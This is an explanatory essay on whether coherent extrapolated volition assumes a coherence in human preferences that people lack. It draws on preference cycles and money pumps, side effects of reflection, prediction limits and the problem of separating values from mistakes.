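# Does coherent extrapolated volition assume a coherence that people lack?

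## What coherent extrapolated volition asks for

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what goal to give a very powerful artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, published it in 2004 through the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The AI would do what people would want if they knew more, thought better and had more self-control. It would act on those wants only to the extent that it could predict them and they agreed with one another.

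In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the builders of a safe superintelligence three tasks: keeping a goal fixed while the system rewrites its own code, choosing a good goal, and finding a framework for goals that does not wipe out humanity by default. He thinks the third is the hardest, but the paper is about the second. Simple goals fail badly when a strong optimiser pursues them. An AI trained to make humans smile, for example, might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. A list of ten moral principles is little better in his view, because it leaves out nearly all of the hundreds of drives in human psychology, and the programmers may be wrong about the ten. He therefore wants the AI to get its goal from people, but not by taking their stated wishes at face value, which he argues against with a story about a man called Fred.

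### Fred and the two boxes

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A does what Fred said but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky describes the failure in several ways: Fred would have been happier opening box B, he will predictably look back and wish he had chosen it, he wanted the box with the diamond and only guessed that it was A, and he would have named B if he had known one more fact. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Extrapolation means using a model of a person to work out what an improved version of that person would want. In Fred's case, this step is so short that people skip it and just say he wants box B.

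Yudkowsky then imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer from a place where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence, and asks him a harder question: what should the code of a safe AI look like? To answer, Fred would need many new facts and skills, several whole disciplines, answers to moral questions he cannot yet ask, and perhaps a better brain. Even a crash course would take years. Versions of Fred whose histories split during those years would probably write different AIs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of these versions as himself. Some of his present wishes are still relevant, though. He doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to build an AI that covered the solar system in paperclips.

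In the box case, Fred lacks only one fact, and learning it would not change how he chooses. But learning enough to specify an AI would make him a very different person. Most of the dispute about CEV concerns cases of this second kind.

A procedure has to lead from the model of Fred to the answer. Yudkowsky calls it a "dynamic" and concedes that its middle step is "something complicated". He adds that calling a program a volition-extrapolator doesn't make it one, since someone could give that name to a program that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves. He wants to approximate an ideal in which the AI has a detailed model of each mind and applies upgrades to it, such as inserting knowledge, letting the person think for a year, or looking at the person's opinions after fifty more years of growing up. The AI would estimate the results without needing a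 perfect simulation. It might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of humanity would accept some proposition, while its predictions for individuals were much less reliable.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky uses three quantities to describe how far an extrapolation deserves trust, and illustrates two of them with a banana.

Spread is unpredictability. There is no spread if a person will predictably want a banana tomorrow, or predictably not want one. The extrapolated volition has spread if there is a 30% chance that the person will want one, depending on events that are random, unknown or too hard to compute. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person would not want a banana if given one tomorrow but would complain indignantly if denied one. Either can occur without the other. The person who would complain may be predictable, and someone whose wants depend on chance may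 be content once the outcome is settled.

Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to the present person, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At short distance, the person would readily agree after hearing the explanation. At medium distance, the person would agree only after long education and argument, but would then find the conclusion obvious. At long distance, the present person would find the volition incomprehensible. Yudkowsky would allow humans to use only short-distance extrapolation on each other, because they extrapolate each other unreliably and like to meddle in each other's lives "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human helper should stop.

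Yudkowsky called all three quantities "ad hoc" and expected to replace them with something more principled. He gave no formula for any of them, so how much muddle is too much is a matter of judgement.

### The definition clause by clause

Yudkowsky defines CEV "in poetic terms" and then comments on each phrase. CEV is our wish if we "knew more", as in the case of Fred and the boxes, and if we "thought faster". For example, someone might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks but, after another week's thought, prefer a simple method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky also uses "thought faster" to cover thinking better, with more neurons if necessary.

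The next condition is that we "were more the people we wished we were". Yudkowsky concedes that "Any given human is inconsistent under reflection." In his example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI inspects Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing, that he hopes to outgrow hatred, and that this hope will strengthen over the years. A less hateful Fred would look back in horror, so the AI leaves the killing out of his medium-distance volition. The case is settled by Fred's meta-preference, meaning a preference about which preferences to have or how to revise them. Meta-preferences can reduce spread, as when a person torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might, as a nicer person, predictably move to Australia. They can also increase it, because a person undecided about what kind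 of person to become will be less certain about thousands of other choices.

The condition that we "had grown up farther together" means the AI must also extrapolate how people influence one another, rather than model what each would become alone.

The AI may act only where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges" and where people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere". Where humanity's future choices are unpredictable, it leaves options open. It weighs how strong and clear wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak and muddled preference of 60%. Preventing something takes less agreement than steering people towards one particular future.

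The last two phrases apply the procedure to itself. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" means that the AI checks whether Fred wants a desire to count before working out what follows from it. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself. Yudkowsky therefore treats CEV as a starting point, used first to find out what procedure people would choose in its place.

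Yudkowsky sees a risk of circularity here, because nobody can work out which definition of wisdom a wiser self would choose without already having some definition of wisdom. His solution is to proceed in steps, asking what the present person would count as wisdom after learning more and thinking faster, extrapolating towards that, and asking again, while keeping track of the growing distance from the present person. The process therefore depends on the present person's existing standards, which set its initial direction.

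### Two senses of coherence

"Coherence" can refer to two properties, and people arguing about CEV can easily confuse them. Coherence within a person is how consistent that person's preferences are with each other and across ways of asking. Agreement between people is how far different people's extrapolated wants coincide. In the proposal's name, the word mainly means agreement, since Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many extrapolated volitions. In a remark quoted in the CEV entry on LessWrong, a discussion site on rationality and AI, he denies that the name asserts "that an extrapolated volition is necessarily coherent". He says it means that the AI should act only on the coherent parts.

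The objection to CEV starts from coherence within a person, and it still applies even though CEV's definition of coherence is about groups. Yudkowsky counts agreement only between volitions that are "unmuddled and unspread" on the point at issue, so each person's volition must be somewhat orderly before it can agree with anyone else's. Two people can each be consistent and want opposite things. A whole population can also share the same inconsistency, so that everyone agrees on every comparison between two options but there is still no overall ranking for an AI to follow.

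### Preference cycles and the money pump

The standard example of such an inconsistency needs only three options. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky imagines someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Preferences are consistent, in the sense used here, when some ranking of the options from best to worst fits every pairwise preference. This person's preferences form a cycle, so no ranking fits them all. If *u* scores how much the person likes each topping, the preferences require *u*(onion) > *u*(pineapple) > *u*(mushroom) > *u*(onion), which no numbers satisfy.

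Preferences can form a cycle for innocent reasons. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who takes the smaller amount whenever the taste is the same. But the drinker can tell one lump from three, and likes three better. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

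Cyclic preferences expose a person to what philosophers call a money pump, a series of trades in which the person pays for something they could have kept for free. The pizza eater starts with a mushroom slice and pays a penny to exchange it for pineapple. The seller then offers two free trades, first onion for the pineapple and then mushroom for the onion. The eater accepts both because they prefer each new slice to the one they have, and ends up with the original slice and a penny less.

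An eater who foresees the whole series can escape this version by stopping at pineapple, so Gustafsson constructs another that works against foresight. Suppose the eater holds an onion slice and knows that up to three offers will follow, ending as soon as one is accepted. The first offer is to pay a penny to keep the onion, the second is to swap it for pineapple, and the third is to swap it for mushroom. Reasoning backwards, the eater would accept the third offer, because they prefer mushroom to onion. The second offer is therefore a choice between pineapple and mushroom, and the eater would take pineapple. The first is then a choice between pineapple and keeping the onion for a penny. The eater pays if they prefer onion to pineapple by more than a penny, although refusing all three offers would have let them keep the onion for free.

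A money pump gives the eater a reason to get rid of the cycle but doesn't determine which ranking should replace it. Three toppings can be strictly ranked in six ways, and any of these rankings would stop the losses. Choosing the ranking that changes the fewest of the eater's original comparisons still leaves a tie, because three of the six reverse only one. To work out what the eater would prefer on reflection, an AI needs some further fact about the eater to break the tie. Much of the dispute between the two sides is about whether there are enough facts of this sort about people.

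### The proposal since 2004

Yudkowsky later restated CEV in the Arbital article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* (last updated in August 2023, according to the LessWrong copy). In this version, the improved people know everything the AI knows, can consider all the arguments as fast as it can, and have perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. Yudkowsky offers CEV as a target only for developers who are "extremely confident" that they can align an AI on complicated goals. He advises against it for a first system because the mission is open-ended, the goal refers back to itself, and even a phrase like "know more" is hard to specify without smuggling in values. He thinks the first advanced AI should do some limited task, and that CEV might be what everyone in a project agrees to try with the second. In a note added in 2023, he wrote that CEV "probably wasn't a good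 move for baseline humans" to attempt, even with a long time to deliberate.

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares return to CEV in *Aligned to whom?*, an undated page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to their September 2025 book. They call CEV "our own stab" at the question of whose values an AI should serve once developers can aim it at anything. They recommend extrapolating from all living humans, which they see as the obvious choice for rival parties to agree on. They also consider the topic a distraction from halting the race to superintelligence, and they acknowledge that CEV may be the wrong approach.

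Other writers still use CEV as a point of comparison. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI to human aspirations, also looks beyond what people choose to what they would want in better conditions, but objects that CEV "requires solving the whole extrapolation problem" first. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a forerunner of its own programme for AI that helps people flourish, but does not assume that flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint.

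Critics argue that CEV assumes each person has an orderly decision process that more knowledge and thought would carry to its conclusion. They say that human thinking is inconsistent and that the act of thinking changes how a person thinks, so extrapolating a person's thinking may give no answer or almost any answer.

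## The objection that human thinking changes the thinker

On Arbital, Yudkowsky describes extrapolation as taking a model of someone's "mind and decision process" and imagining a counterfactual version of it. In his example, a friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade, so the helper brings that. As with Fred and the two boxes, the extrapolation changes only the friend's information, not the friend's way of choosing.

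Critics doubt that a person's way of choosing would stay the same under the much larger changes that CEV asks for. Their argument has four steps:

1. To extrapolate a person, an AI changes the inputs to the person's decision process, such as what they know and how long they think, and reads off what the process returns.
2. The result shows what the person would want only if the process stays fixed while the AI queries it.
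3. Human thinking alters the thinker's memory, mood and motivation as it runs.
4. A person therefore has no fixed process to query, and extrapolating them gives no definite answer.

Hardly anyone denies that thinking changes people to some degree. The argument depends on how much it changes them and on whether extrapolation needs a process that stays fixed.

### Pure functions and people

The second premise requires what programmers call a pure function, which ploeh blog's *Functional architecture* (2018) defines as deterministic and free of side effects. A function that doubles numbers is pure because it always returns 6 when given 3, whatever numbers it has doubled before, and changes nothing else. If people were like this, the AI could ask them for verdicts on any number of options in any order.

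According to the critics, considering an option changes a person as well as producing a verdict, and the changed person then answers the next question. A side effect is any such change beyond the answer itself, such as a memory, a shift of mood, or a new interest in the subject.

As ploeh blog explains, a pure function also cannot call an impure one, because the caller would then produce the side effect or the unpredictability too. An extrapolation procedure would likewise be impure if one of its steps was to ask a person a question, even if every other step was pure.

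### An example in which order matters

Side effects can make a person's answers depend on the order of the questions, as a toy model shows. Suppose a person's disposition to say yes is a number that starts at 0.5, and the person endorses a proposal if the number is at least 0.6 when asked about it. Considering proposal A raises the number by 0.2, perhaps because A is cheering to think about, and considering proposal B lowers it by 0.2. The number changes only after the person has answered.

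| Order | Question | Disposition when the question comes | Verdict | Disposition afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A | 0.5 | reject | 0.7 |
| A, then B | B | 0.7 | endorse | 0.5 |
| B, then A | B | 0.5 | reject | 0.3 |
| B, then A | A | 0.3 | reject | 0.5 |

If A comes first, the person rejects A and endorses B. If B comes first, they reject both. Either way, the disposition ends back at 0.5, so someone who examined the person only before and after the two questions would not detect the difference.

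The model also makes the critics' case look stronger than it is. If the person has considered A *a* times and B *b* times, the disposition is 0.5 + 0.2(*a* − *b*), which reaches 0.6 only when *a* is larger than *b*. The person therefore endorses the next proposal, whatever it is, if they have considered A more often than B, and rejects it otherwise. Real people's judgments depend partly on the proposal itself. Suppose a third proposal, C, has so much in its favour that the person endorses it at any disposition of 0.2 or more. The disposition never falls below 0.3 in either order, so the person endorses C whenever they consider it.

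Side effects change a verdict only when they are large enough to push the person across the threshold. A strong preference can survive many of them, while a weak one may depend on what the person happened to think about beforehand. The model doesn't establish how many of people's important preferences are this weak. Finding out requires experiments on how asking a question changes the answer.

Side effects also complicate the money pump. The pizza eater with cyclic preferences loses a penny because the preferences stay the same through all three trades. If swapping mushroom for pineapple changes the eater's tastes, the eater may refuse the next trade. A cycle that an observer pieces together from separate choices may therefore never cost the eater anything. But changing tastes are generally a poor defence, since someone who pays a penny to get pineapple in one mood and another penny to get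 rid of it in the next also loses money.

### How much thinking changes a brain

MikkW, a LessWrong contributor, gives the third premise a physical basis. MikkW says that reward and punishment signals release chemicals that make the brain rearrange itself, so a brain is always changing the structures it thinks with. Critics of CEV have compared this to brain surgery that continues in tiny steps until death.

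An AI could not avoid the problem by freezing a simulated brain while questioning it. CEV is about what people would want if they knew more, and a brain has to change to learn. The critics add that a simulated brain whose chemistry did not update normally might no longer be human in any way that matters to its decisions.

But according to The Conversation's *Psychedelics plus psychotherapy can trigger rapid changes in the brain*, the human brain usually changes slowly and with effort, as when someone learns a language or recovers from a stroke, although rapid and lasting changes do happen. Someone who learns that the diamond is in box B gains a memory and little else. Many changes in a person's brain may also have no effect on what they want. A student who masters calculus presumably has a different brain, but may have the same taste in food, friends and politics.

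The critics therefore need to show that thinking changes a person's motives, and changes them enough to alter the verdicts in question. MikkW's point is relevant because reward signals affect what people pursue as well as what they remember. But its force depends on the length of the extrapolation, since the rewiring hardly matters over one question but could matter a great deal over the years of study that Fred the hunter-gatherer would need.

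### Laplace's demon

A thought experiment from physics helps to test whether this difficulty is only a practical one that a clever enough AI would overcome. In 1814, the French scholar Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could analyse all of this data. Later writers called it Laplace's demon. It would be uncertain of nothing and would see the future as clearly as the past.

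Suppose the demon studies a woman called Clara. It knows every particle in her body and surroundings and every physical law, so it can compute everything she will ever do. It has none of a real AI's practical limits. If even the demon could not tell what Clara would want if she knew more, better prediction would not be enough to make CEV work.

Chaos is one reason for doubt. *Can Brazilian butterfly flaps destroy the universe?* (Vastola, 2020) considers a demon that knows the positions and momenta of all particles with small errors. Most systems of interacting particles are chaotic, so these errors grow exponentially. An error of size *ε* grows to about *ε*·e^(*λt*) after a time *t*, where *λ* measures how chaotic the system is. If a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size *E*, it lasts for about ln(*E*/*ε*)/*λ*. Making the measurements a thousand times more precise therefore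 lengthens the forecast by only ln(1000)/*λ*, or about 6.9/*λ*, however long it was already. The atmosphere is chaotic, and Vastola reports that even the best possible instruments and model would probably not extend weather forecasts beyond a few weeks.

A demon made of matter would also face limits on computation. Vastola cites an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd that simulating the history of the universe since the big bang would take roughly 10¹²⁰ operations on 10¹²⁰ bits. No computer inside the universe could do this fast enough to predict events before they happened.

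Chaos and limited computing power could stop a real AI from finding out what Clara would want, but there may still be an answer to find. Laplace's original demon has no errors that could grow. Large-scale patterns can also be predictable when the details are not. Vastola notes that physicists describe many gases by their temperature and pressure, though tracking the molecules would be hopeless. Yudkowsky's AI would similarly predict what share of humanity would accept a proposition without being sure about any individual. Chaos alone does not settle whether human reflection has patterns of this kind.

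Even a perfect demon faces another difficulty, because it can predict what a person will do without knowing what she wants. Suppose the demon computes that Clara, faced with Fred's two boxes, will reach for box A. It has predicted only how her arm will move. Clara may want that particular box, or she may want the diamond and have guessed wrongly where it is. To tell which, the demon needs an account of which physical states count as wanting and which count as believing, and a list of particles does not include one.

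Vastola reaches a related conclusion when he designs a second demon, which obeys the limits of physics and is meant to answer as many questions as possible. He has to equip it to think in emergent concepts such as "person" and "chair", which have no place in the basic description of matter, because it could hardly answer questions about people or chairs without them.

A defender of CEV could say that the demon should compute what Clara would reply if asked what she wants, but her reply is also behaviour. She may be mistaken or lying, and if she is like the person in the toy model, her reply may depend on the previous question. So the gap between behaviour and preference is real, but it is part of the problem of separating values from errors, and it would arise even for someone whose thinking had no side effects.

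The phrase "if she knew more" raises a problem more closely related to changes in the thinker. The demon can compute what follows from Clara's present state, but to find out what she would want if she knew more, it has to alter that state and compute what follows from the altered one. She might read a fact in a textbook, hear it from a friend, hear it from someone she despises, or wake up with it already in her memory. Each would teach her the same fact but leave her brain in a different state. The laws of physics determine what happens after each, but not which of the resulting women is "Clara, knowing more".

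How Clara learns a fact makes no difference when the fact is the location of a diamond, because she will want box B either way. It matters when the new knowledge is a moral argument, a religious text or several years of history, because how she learns it affects whom she trusts and what she comes to care about. This is the most damaging version of the analogy, because even complete knowledge doesn't help the demon. It knows what would happen after every possible change to Clara, but it still has no instruction about which change to make.

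CEV offers a partial answer, since it lets Clara's own meta-preferences guide the procedure. She probably has some. She might prefer to learn history from several historians who disagree rather than from one propagandist, and she might refuse to let anyone write beliefs directly into her brain. Such preferences would rule out many possible changes but are unlikely to leave only one, since few people have opinions about the order in which to read ten thousand books.

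### Making a person smarter

CEV also depends on what people would want if they "thought faster", with more neurons if necessary. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has argued that there may be no single right way to scale a person up.

Ngo made the point while recounting a conversation about contradictions in people's moral preferences. His friend thought that a contradiction would break the thinking of a person with a brain orders of magnitude larger, so growing smarter would force the person to resolve it. Ngo replied that a much smarter agent might still be a patchwork of loosely connected parts, as humans are, and that how the patchwork grew would depend on how someone enlarged it.

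His point becomes clear when we try to decide where Clara's extra neurons should go. They could improve her working memory, so that she follows longer arguments. They could also make her better at imagining other people's feelings, or at noticing when a conclusion feels wrong. Clara would think better than she does now if she had ten times the capacity for argument and the same capacity for sympathy, or the reverse, but the two upgrades might turn her into different moral thinkers.

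Ngo connects this with a disagreement about the nature of reasoning. Physicists can describe momentum with a precise equation. Biologists often use the concept of evolutionary fitness, but nobody can write a simple equation for an animal's fitness, because it depends on the whole animal and its surroundings. Ngo calls the view that reasoning is more like momentum "realism about rationality". People who hold it find it natural to suppose that an idealised process of reflection is roughly well defined, and that its outcome doesn't depend much on morally arbitrary details. If reasoning is more like fitness, a description of Clara as a set of beliefs and goals may predict her behaviour well in everyday life but fail badly when we imagine her as a superintelligence.

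Ngo also questioned which part of a person the extrapolation should follow. Many people identify with their slow, deliberate thinking and see their quick reactions as something it struggles to control. Ngo finds it just as sensible to identify with the quick reactions and see deliberation as mostly a source of excuses for them. On this view, an AI that strengthened Clara's deliberation would mostly make her better at excusing her quick reactions.

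Ngo no longer holds the general position from which he argued this. In a comment on *Agent foundations* (Alex_Altair, 2025), about a month after it was published, he said that his views had changed "dramatically" and that he now endorsed something very close to what he had called rationality realism, though he would have to reread his old essay to see how close. He thinks researchers should treat ethics and sociology much more like physics. He did not withdraw the claim about scaling people up. His change of mind is a reason not to rely on his authority, but it doesn't solve the problem of where to put the extra neurons.

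### When a prediction changes what it predicts

So far, Clara has not heard the demon's prediction. If she does hear it, the demon must also predict her reaction to it. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, studies an extreme case, a box with a green light and a red light. Anyone can enter a prediction of which light the box will flash, and it then flashes the other one. The box is easy to build and entirely deterministic. Yet if it works properly, a predictor that has to reveal its prediction to the box will always be wrong, however much it knows about the past and however fast it computes.

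The predictor fails because its announcement is one of the causes of what it is trying to predict. It would need to predict its own prediction, revise it accordingly, and then revise it again. It avoids this problem if it keeps the prediction hidden. If someone else tells the box "green", the predictor can be sure that the box will flash red.

Ismael imagines the opposite case, in which someone asks a predictor what answer it is about to display. Any answer will be true once displayed, so the facts do not constrain which answer it displays.

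Both cases can be described with a function *f*, where *f*(*p*) is what a person would want after being told that they would want *p*. The announcement is correct only if *f*(*p*) = *p*. For someone as contrary as the box, no *p* satisfies this, so every announcement is false. For someone who adopts whatever wish the AI attributes to them, every *p* satisfies it, so the AI can announce anything. Critics expect extrapolation in general to fail in these two ways, by giving no answer or by allowing almost any answer. The friend who wanted orange juice lies between the extremes and would probably just agree if told that they would want the lemonade.

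People often react to predictions. Ismael points out that public election forecasts influence who votes, and that investors base their decisions on what other investors predict. An AI that published humanity's extrapolated volition would be making this kind of forecast about a subject people feel strongly about, and people also have feelings about an AI telling them what they want.

The AI could avoid the effect for a while by not revealing its results. But people would notice what it did, and merely knowing about the procedure might change them. In *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the writer expects to value discovery much less in a world where CEV exists, since things might remain unknown only because humanity had chosen to discover them for itself. A researcher would then be working behind an artificial barrier and would have less reason to be proud of the result.

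The later version of CEV, in which the improved people know everything the AI knows, has a further problem of this kind. If their knowledge includes the AI's predictions of what they will want, learning those predictions during the extrapolation could change what they want, so the AI has to find a prediction that would still come true after they learned it. The designers could avoid this by withholding the predictions from them. This would be a sensible exception, but it is another decision about how to change a person that the phrase "knew more" leaves open.

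Even a pure function can have effects beyond its output if something else predicts it. The essay *Functional Side Effects* illustrates this with Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take two boxes or only the second. The first box holds $1,000. In the usual version, a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box if it expects the player to take that box alone, and has otherwise left it empty. The player's reasoning only produces a choice, but its result is linked to the contents of the box. CEV would put everyone in a similar position, since an AI would act on predictions of what their reasoning would conclude.

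### Simulating the whole person

The reply to the critics is that extrapolation does not need a fixed decision process. If considering a question changes Clara, the AI can simulate the change along with her answer, then ask the changed Clara the next question. To do this, the AI must model her mood, memory and motives as well as her opinions.

In the toy model, this amounts to a change of notation. Let *F* be a function that takes a disposition and a question, and returns a verdict and a new disposition. Then *F*(0.5, A) = (reject, 0.7) and *F*(0.7, B) = (endorse, 0.5). Although the person changes from one question to the next, *F* is pure because it always returns the same pair for the same disposition and question.

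Programmers use the same device. In *Thinking Functional*, a discussion on a forum for the programming language Elixir, a contributor describes how another language, Haskell, handles side effects. A Haskell function that would otherwise change something in the world returns a value representing the changed state of the world, and the program passes such values along a chain. Each function remains pure even though the program as a whole can have any number of effects.

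Meteorologists forecast the weather on the same principle. The atmosphere changes from hour to hour, and today's winds alter tomorrow's, but forecasters can still predict it because they compute each state from an earlier one using laws that stay the same. The forecasts are useful for as long as the errors stay small.

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal already had this form. Letting a simulated person think for a year, or consulting them after fifty more years of growing up, makes sense only if the simulated person changes along the way. The second premise of the critics' argument therefore misdescribes CEV. MikkW's point about the brain's rewiring does not support that premise, since an accurate simulation would include the rewiring. But the rewiring does make CEV harder to carry out, because a simulation that left out some slow effect of reward on motivation might go badly wrong over fifty years.

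The reply is correct that side effects alone do not prevent an AI from working out what a person would say after a given course of reflection. One participant in a discussion of the essay *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do* adds that a superintelligence could compute someone's decision process and the decision would still be that person's.

### Which simulation to run, and when to stop

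An AI with a perfect simulation of Clara still has to choose the conditions under which to run it. In the toy model, *F* gives the correct result for both orders of A and B, but the person endorses B in only one of them. *F* does not specify which order to use, and ten questions have 3,628,800 possible orders. In a real extrapolation, the AI would also have to choose who talks to Clara, how much she sleeps, whether she starts on a good day or a bad one, and which parts of her brain get the extra neurons.

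The AI might run many simulations and compare them. The person rejects A in both orders and endorses B in only one, so an AI that gave the orders equal weight would be certain about A but undecided about B. Yudkowsky calls this variation in the verdict "spread". But the result depends on which simulations the AI includes. If the AI asks about A twice in a row in one of them, the person rejects A at 0.5, rises to 0.7, and endorses A the second time, so the verdict on A has spread too. Someone has to decide whether hearing a proposal twice is a fair way to reflect on it or just wears the person down.

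Another participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* describes the ways a person's reflection could go as a tree, which branches according to what the person might observe, think and decide. The participant thinks the person should consult a map of the whole tree before choosing a branch. The participant hopes that the branches do not diverge chaotically, but would accept clusters of branches that end in sufficient agreement. Whether long reflection converges in this way depends on what people are like, and we cannot settle it in advance by choosing a method.

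The AI also has to decide when to stop a simulation. Suppose it asks about A once and then about B twice. The person rejects A and rises to 0.7, endorses B and falls to 0.5, and then rejects B when asked again. The person favours B if the AI stops after the second question, but opposes it if the AI stops after the third. Yudkowsky's stepwise procedure tracks the distance from the present person, but he set no limit on it. Clara after one year may disagree with Clara after fifty, even if the AI simulates both perfectly.

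## Whether a person's values can be told apart from their mistakes

Even if Clara's thinking had no side effects, an AI would still have to decide which parts of her mind to correct. Extrapolation replaces a person's false beliefs but keeps what the person cares about. A helper who brings Fred box B treats "the diamond is in box A" as a belief to correct and "I want the diamond" as a value to keep. Fred's beliefs and values are easy to tell apart in such a small example, but critics of CEV doubt that an AI could do the same for a whole person.

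### Goals with beliefs inside them

In a June 2007 discussion on the Singularity Institute's blog, Ricky Loynd summarised an objection that he shared with another commenter, known as Roko. They argued that CEV needs an AI that can keep a person's goals while replacing the person's beliefs with its own more accurate ones, but that most human goals contain beliefs. Fred might want a diamond because he thinks it will persuade Mary to marry him, and want to marry Mary because he thinks she is kind.

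Loynd argued that if the AI keeps removing such layers, it will eventually reach biological drives, which animals have too. By then it will have removed what people value in one another. When someone dies, the family does not grieve for a particular mix of drives, which an identical twin might still have. The AI therefore needs a rule for which beliefs to replace, and Loynd denied that a few toy examples with an obvious dividing line show that a general rule exists.

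Roko later gave the extreme case of the man behind Time Cube, a website claiming that each day on Earth is really four days at once. Roko suspected that little of the man would remain without his delusions, and that there was no single correct way to extrapolate him. But Roko also thought that everyone's beliefs and desires are separate to some degree, and that in some people they are separate enough to leave a fairly clear and unique way to help them.

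Loynd's argument goes too far in one respect. The AI is meant to replace only false beliefs, so if Mary really is kind, Fred's wish to marry her survives. The difficulty is with values that rest on false beliefs, and even these values can outlast the beliefs. Suppose a monk fasts because he thinks God commands it, and over thirty years comes to love the discipline itself. If he lost his faith, he might stop fasting or carry on, and it is not obvious which choice would better reflect the values he has now.

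### The number theorist

In *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009), Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to LessWrong, describes a toy agent as a test for any method of extracting preferences. The agent has an unconscious part, the "master", which wants health, sex, status and power. Its conscious part, the "slave", controls everything the agent says and does. The master can influence the slave only by rewarding it with pleasure, punishing it with pain, and rewriting its goals. The slave seeks pleasure, avoids pain, and pursues whatever other goals the master has given it, normally without noticing the master's influence.

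Suppose the master makes the slave sincerely obsessed with number theory as a way to gain status. When circumstances change, the master changes the goal, and the agent suddenly realises, just as sincerely, that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and that it should go into politics and philanthropy. Dai thinks the model also explains why some people seek power for altruistic reasons and lose their altruism once they have it.

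Dai considers three rules for working out what this agent wants. An AI that treated the agent as a whole would count the master's goals as the real ones and number theory as a means to them, so it might offer the mathematician an easier route to fame. An AI that counted only the slave's goals would help with the theorems, but if it examined the agent a year later, it would help with philanthropy instead. Dai thinks the answer should not depend on timing. The AI could also look for a compromise between master and slave, but Dai says he does not understand the rationale for one. A commenter suggested that a compromise would give the slave goals that the master needed to change less often, but warned that this could be harmful because the gap between what people profess and what they pursue helps them win allies.

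The rules give different answers about which of the agent's thoughts are mistakes. If the master's goals are the real ones, the agent's thought "I love mathematics for its own sake" is a false belief about itself, whereas it is accurate if the slave's goals are. Dai's description of how the agent works does not settle whose goals are the real ones. A commenter asked what the slave would want if someone told it about the master, which is roughly how CEV would proceed. Dai replied that he didn't know, and that this was one of the questions he was asking.

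Other commenters objected to the model itself. One said that it explains a person by putting two little people inside, though neither part of a real mind is an agent in its own right. Another thought that our evolved unconscious drives make little sense outside the environment that shaped them, so there is no master with coherent goals. If so, the model exaggerates how organised the unconscious mind is. The rule that favours the master would then have no definite goals to extract, though this wouldn't make the conscious goals any more stable.

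### Planners and rewards

A commenter on Dai's post wrote, "One agent's bias is another agent's heuristic." Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this idea into a theorem. They represent what a person wants as a reward *R*, which gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. A planner *p* turns a reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and irrationality. The person's behaviour, π, lists what they do in every situation. A planner and a reward fit the person if *p*(*R*) = π. The AI knows π perfectly and has to work out *p* and *R*.

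Suppose that Fred reaches for box A. At least four pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for box A | Reward for box B | Fred's choice | What would help Fred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | A | Box A |
| Anti-rational: picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | A | Box B |
| Indifferent: picks A whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | A | Either box |
| Misinformed: seeks the higher reward but has the boxes mixed up | 0 | 1 | A | Box B |

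Only the misinformed planner matches Yudkowsky's story. The anti-rational one also implies that Fred needs box B, but only by coincidence. Suppose the helper opens both boxes and Fred now reaches for B. Someone who thinks Fred is anti-rational can give box B a reward of −1 in this new situation and conclude that he would rather have A. Fred may protest that he wanted the diamond all along, but an anti-rational Fred would say the opposite of what he wants.

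The general proof pairs any reward with a planner that ignores the reward and returns the person's policy, π. The pair fits the person's behaviour, so no amount of behaviour rules out any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show how badly an AI could do as a consequence. The AI's regret is the difference between the value it achieves and the best value it could have achieved. Whatever the AI does, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible, and the person's behaviour cannot exclude that reward.

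### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists face a similar problem when they fit a curve to data. Infinitely many curves pass through the same points, and scientists usually choose a simple one. It would be natural to pick a planner and a reward the same way, because the idea that Fred always does what he least wants sounds contrived.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward reproduces all of the person's behaviour, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But the rational, anti-rational and indifferent pairs are hardly more complex than the behaviour. Given a program that reproduces everything Fred does, a programmer needs only a few more lines to define a reward of 1 for whatever Fred does and 0 for everything else, or a planner that ignores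 rewards and copies him. If *K* is the length of the shortest program, then

*K*(any of these three pairs) ≤ *K*(simplest fitting pair) + *c*,

where *c* is a small constant for the extra lines. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot rule these pairs out.

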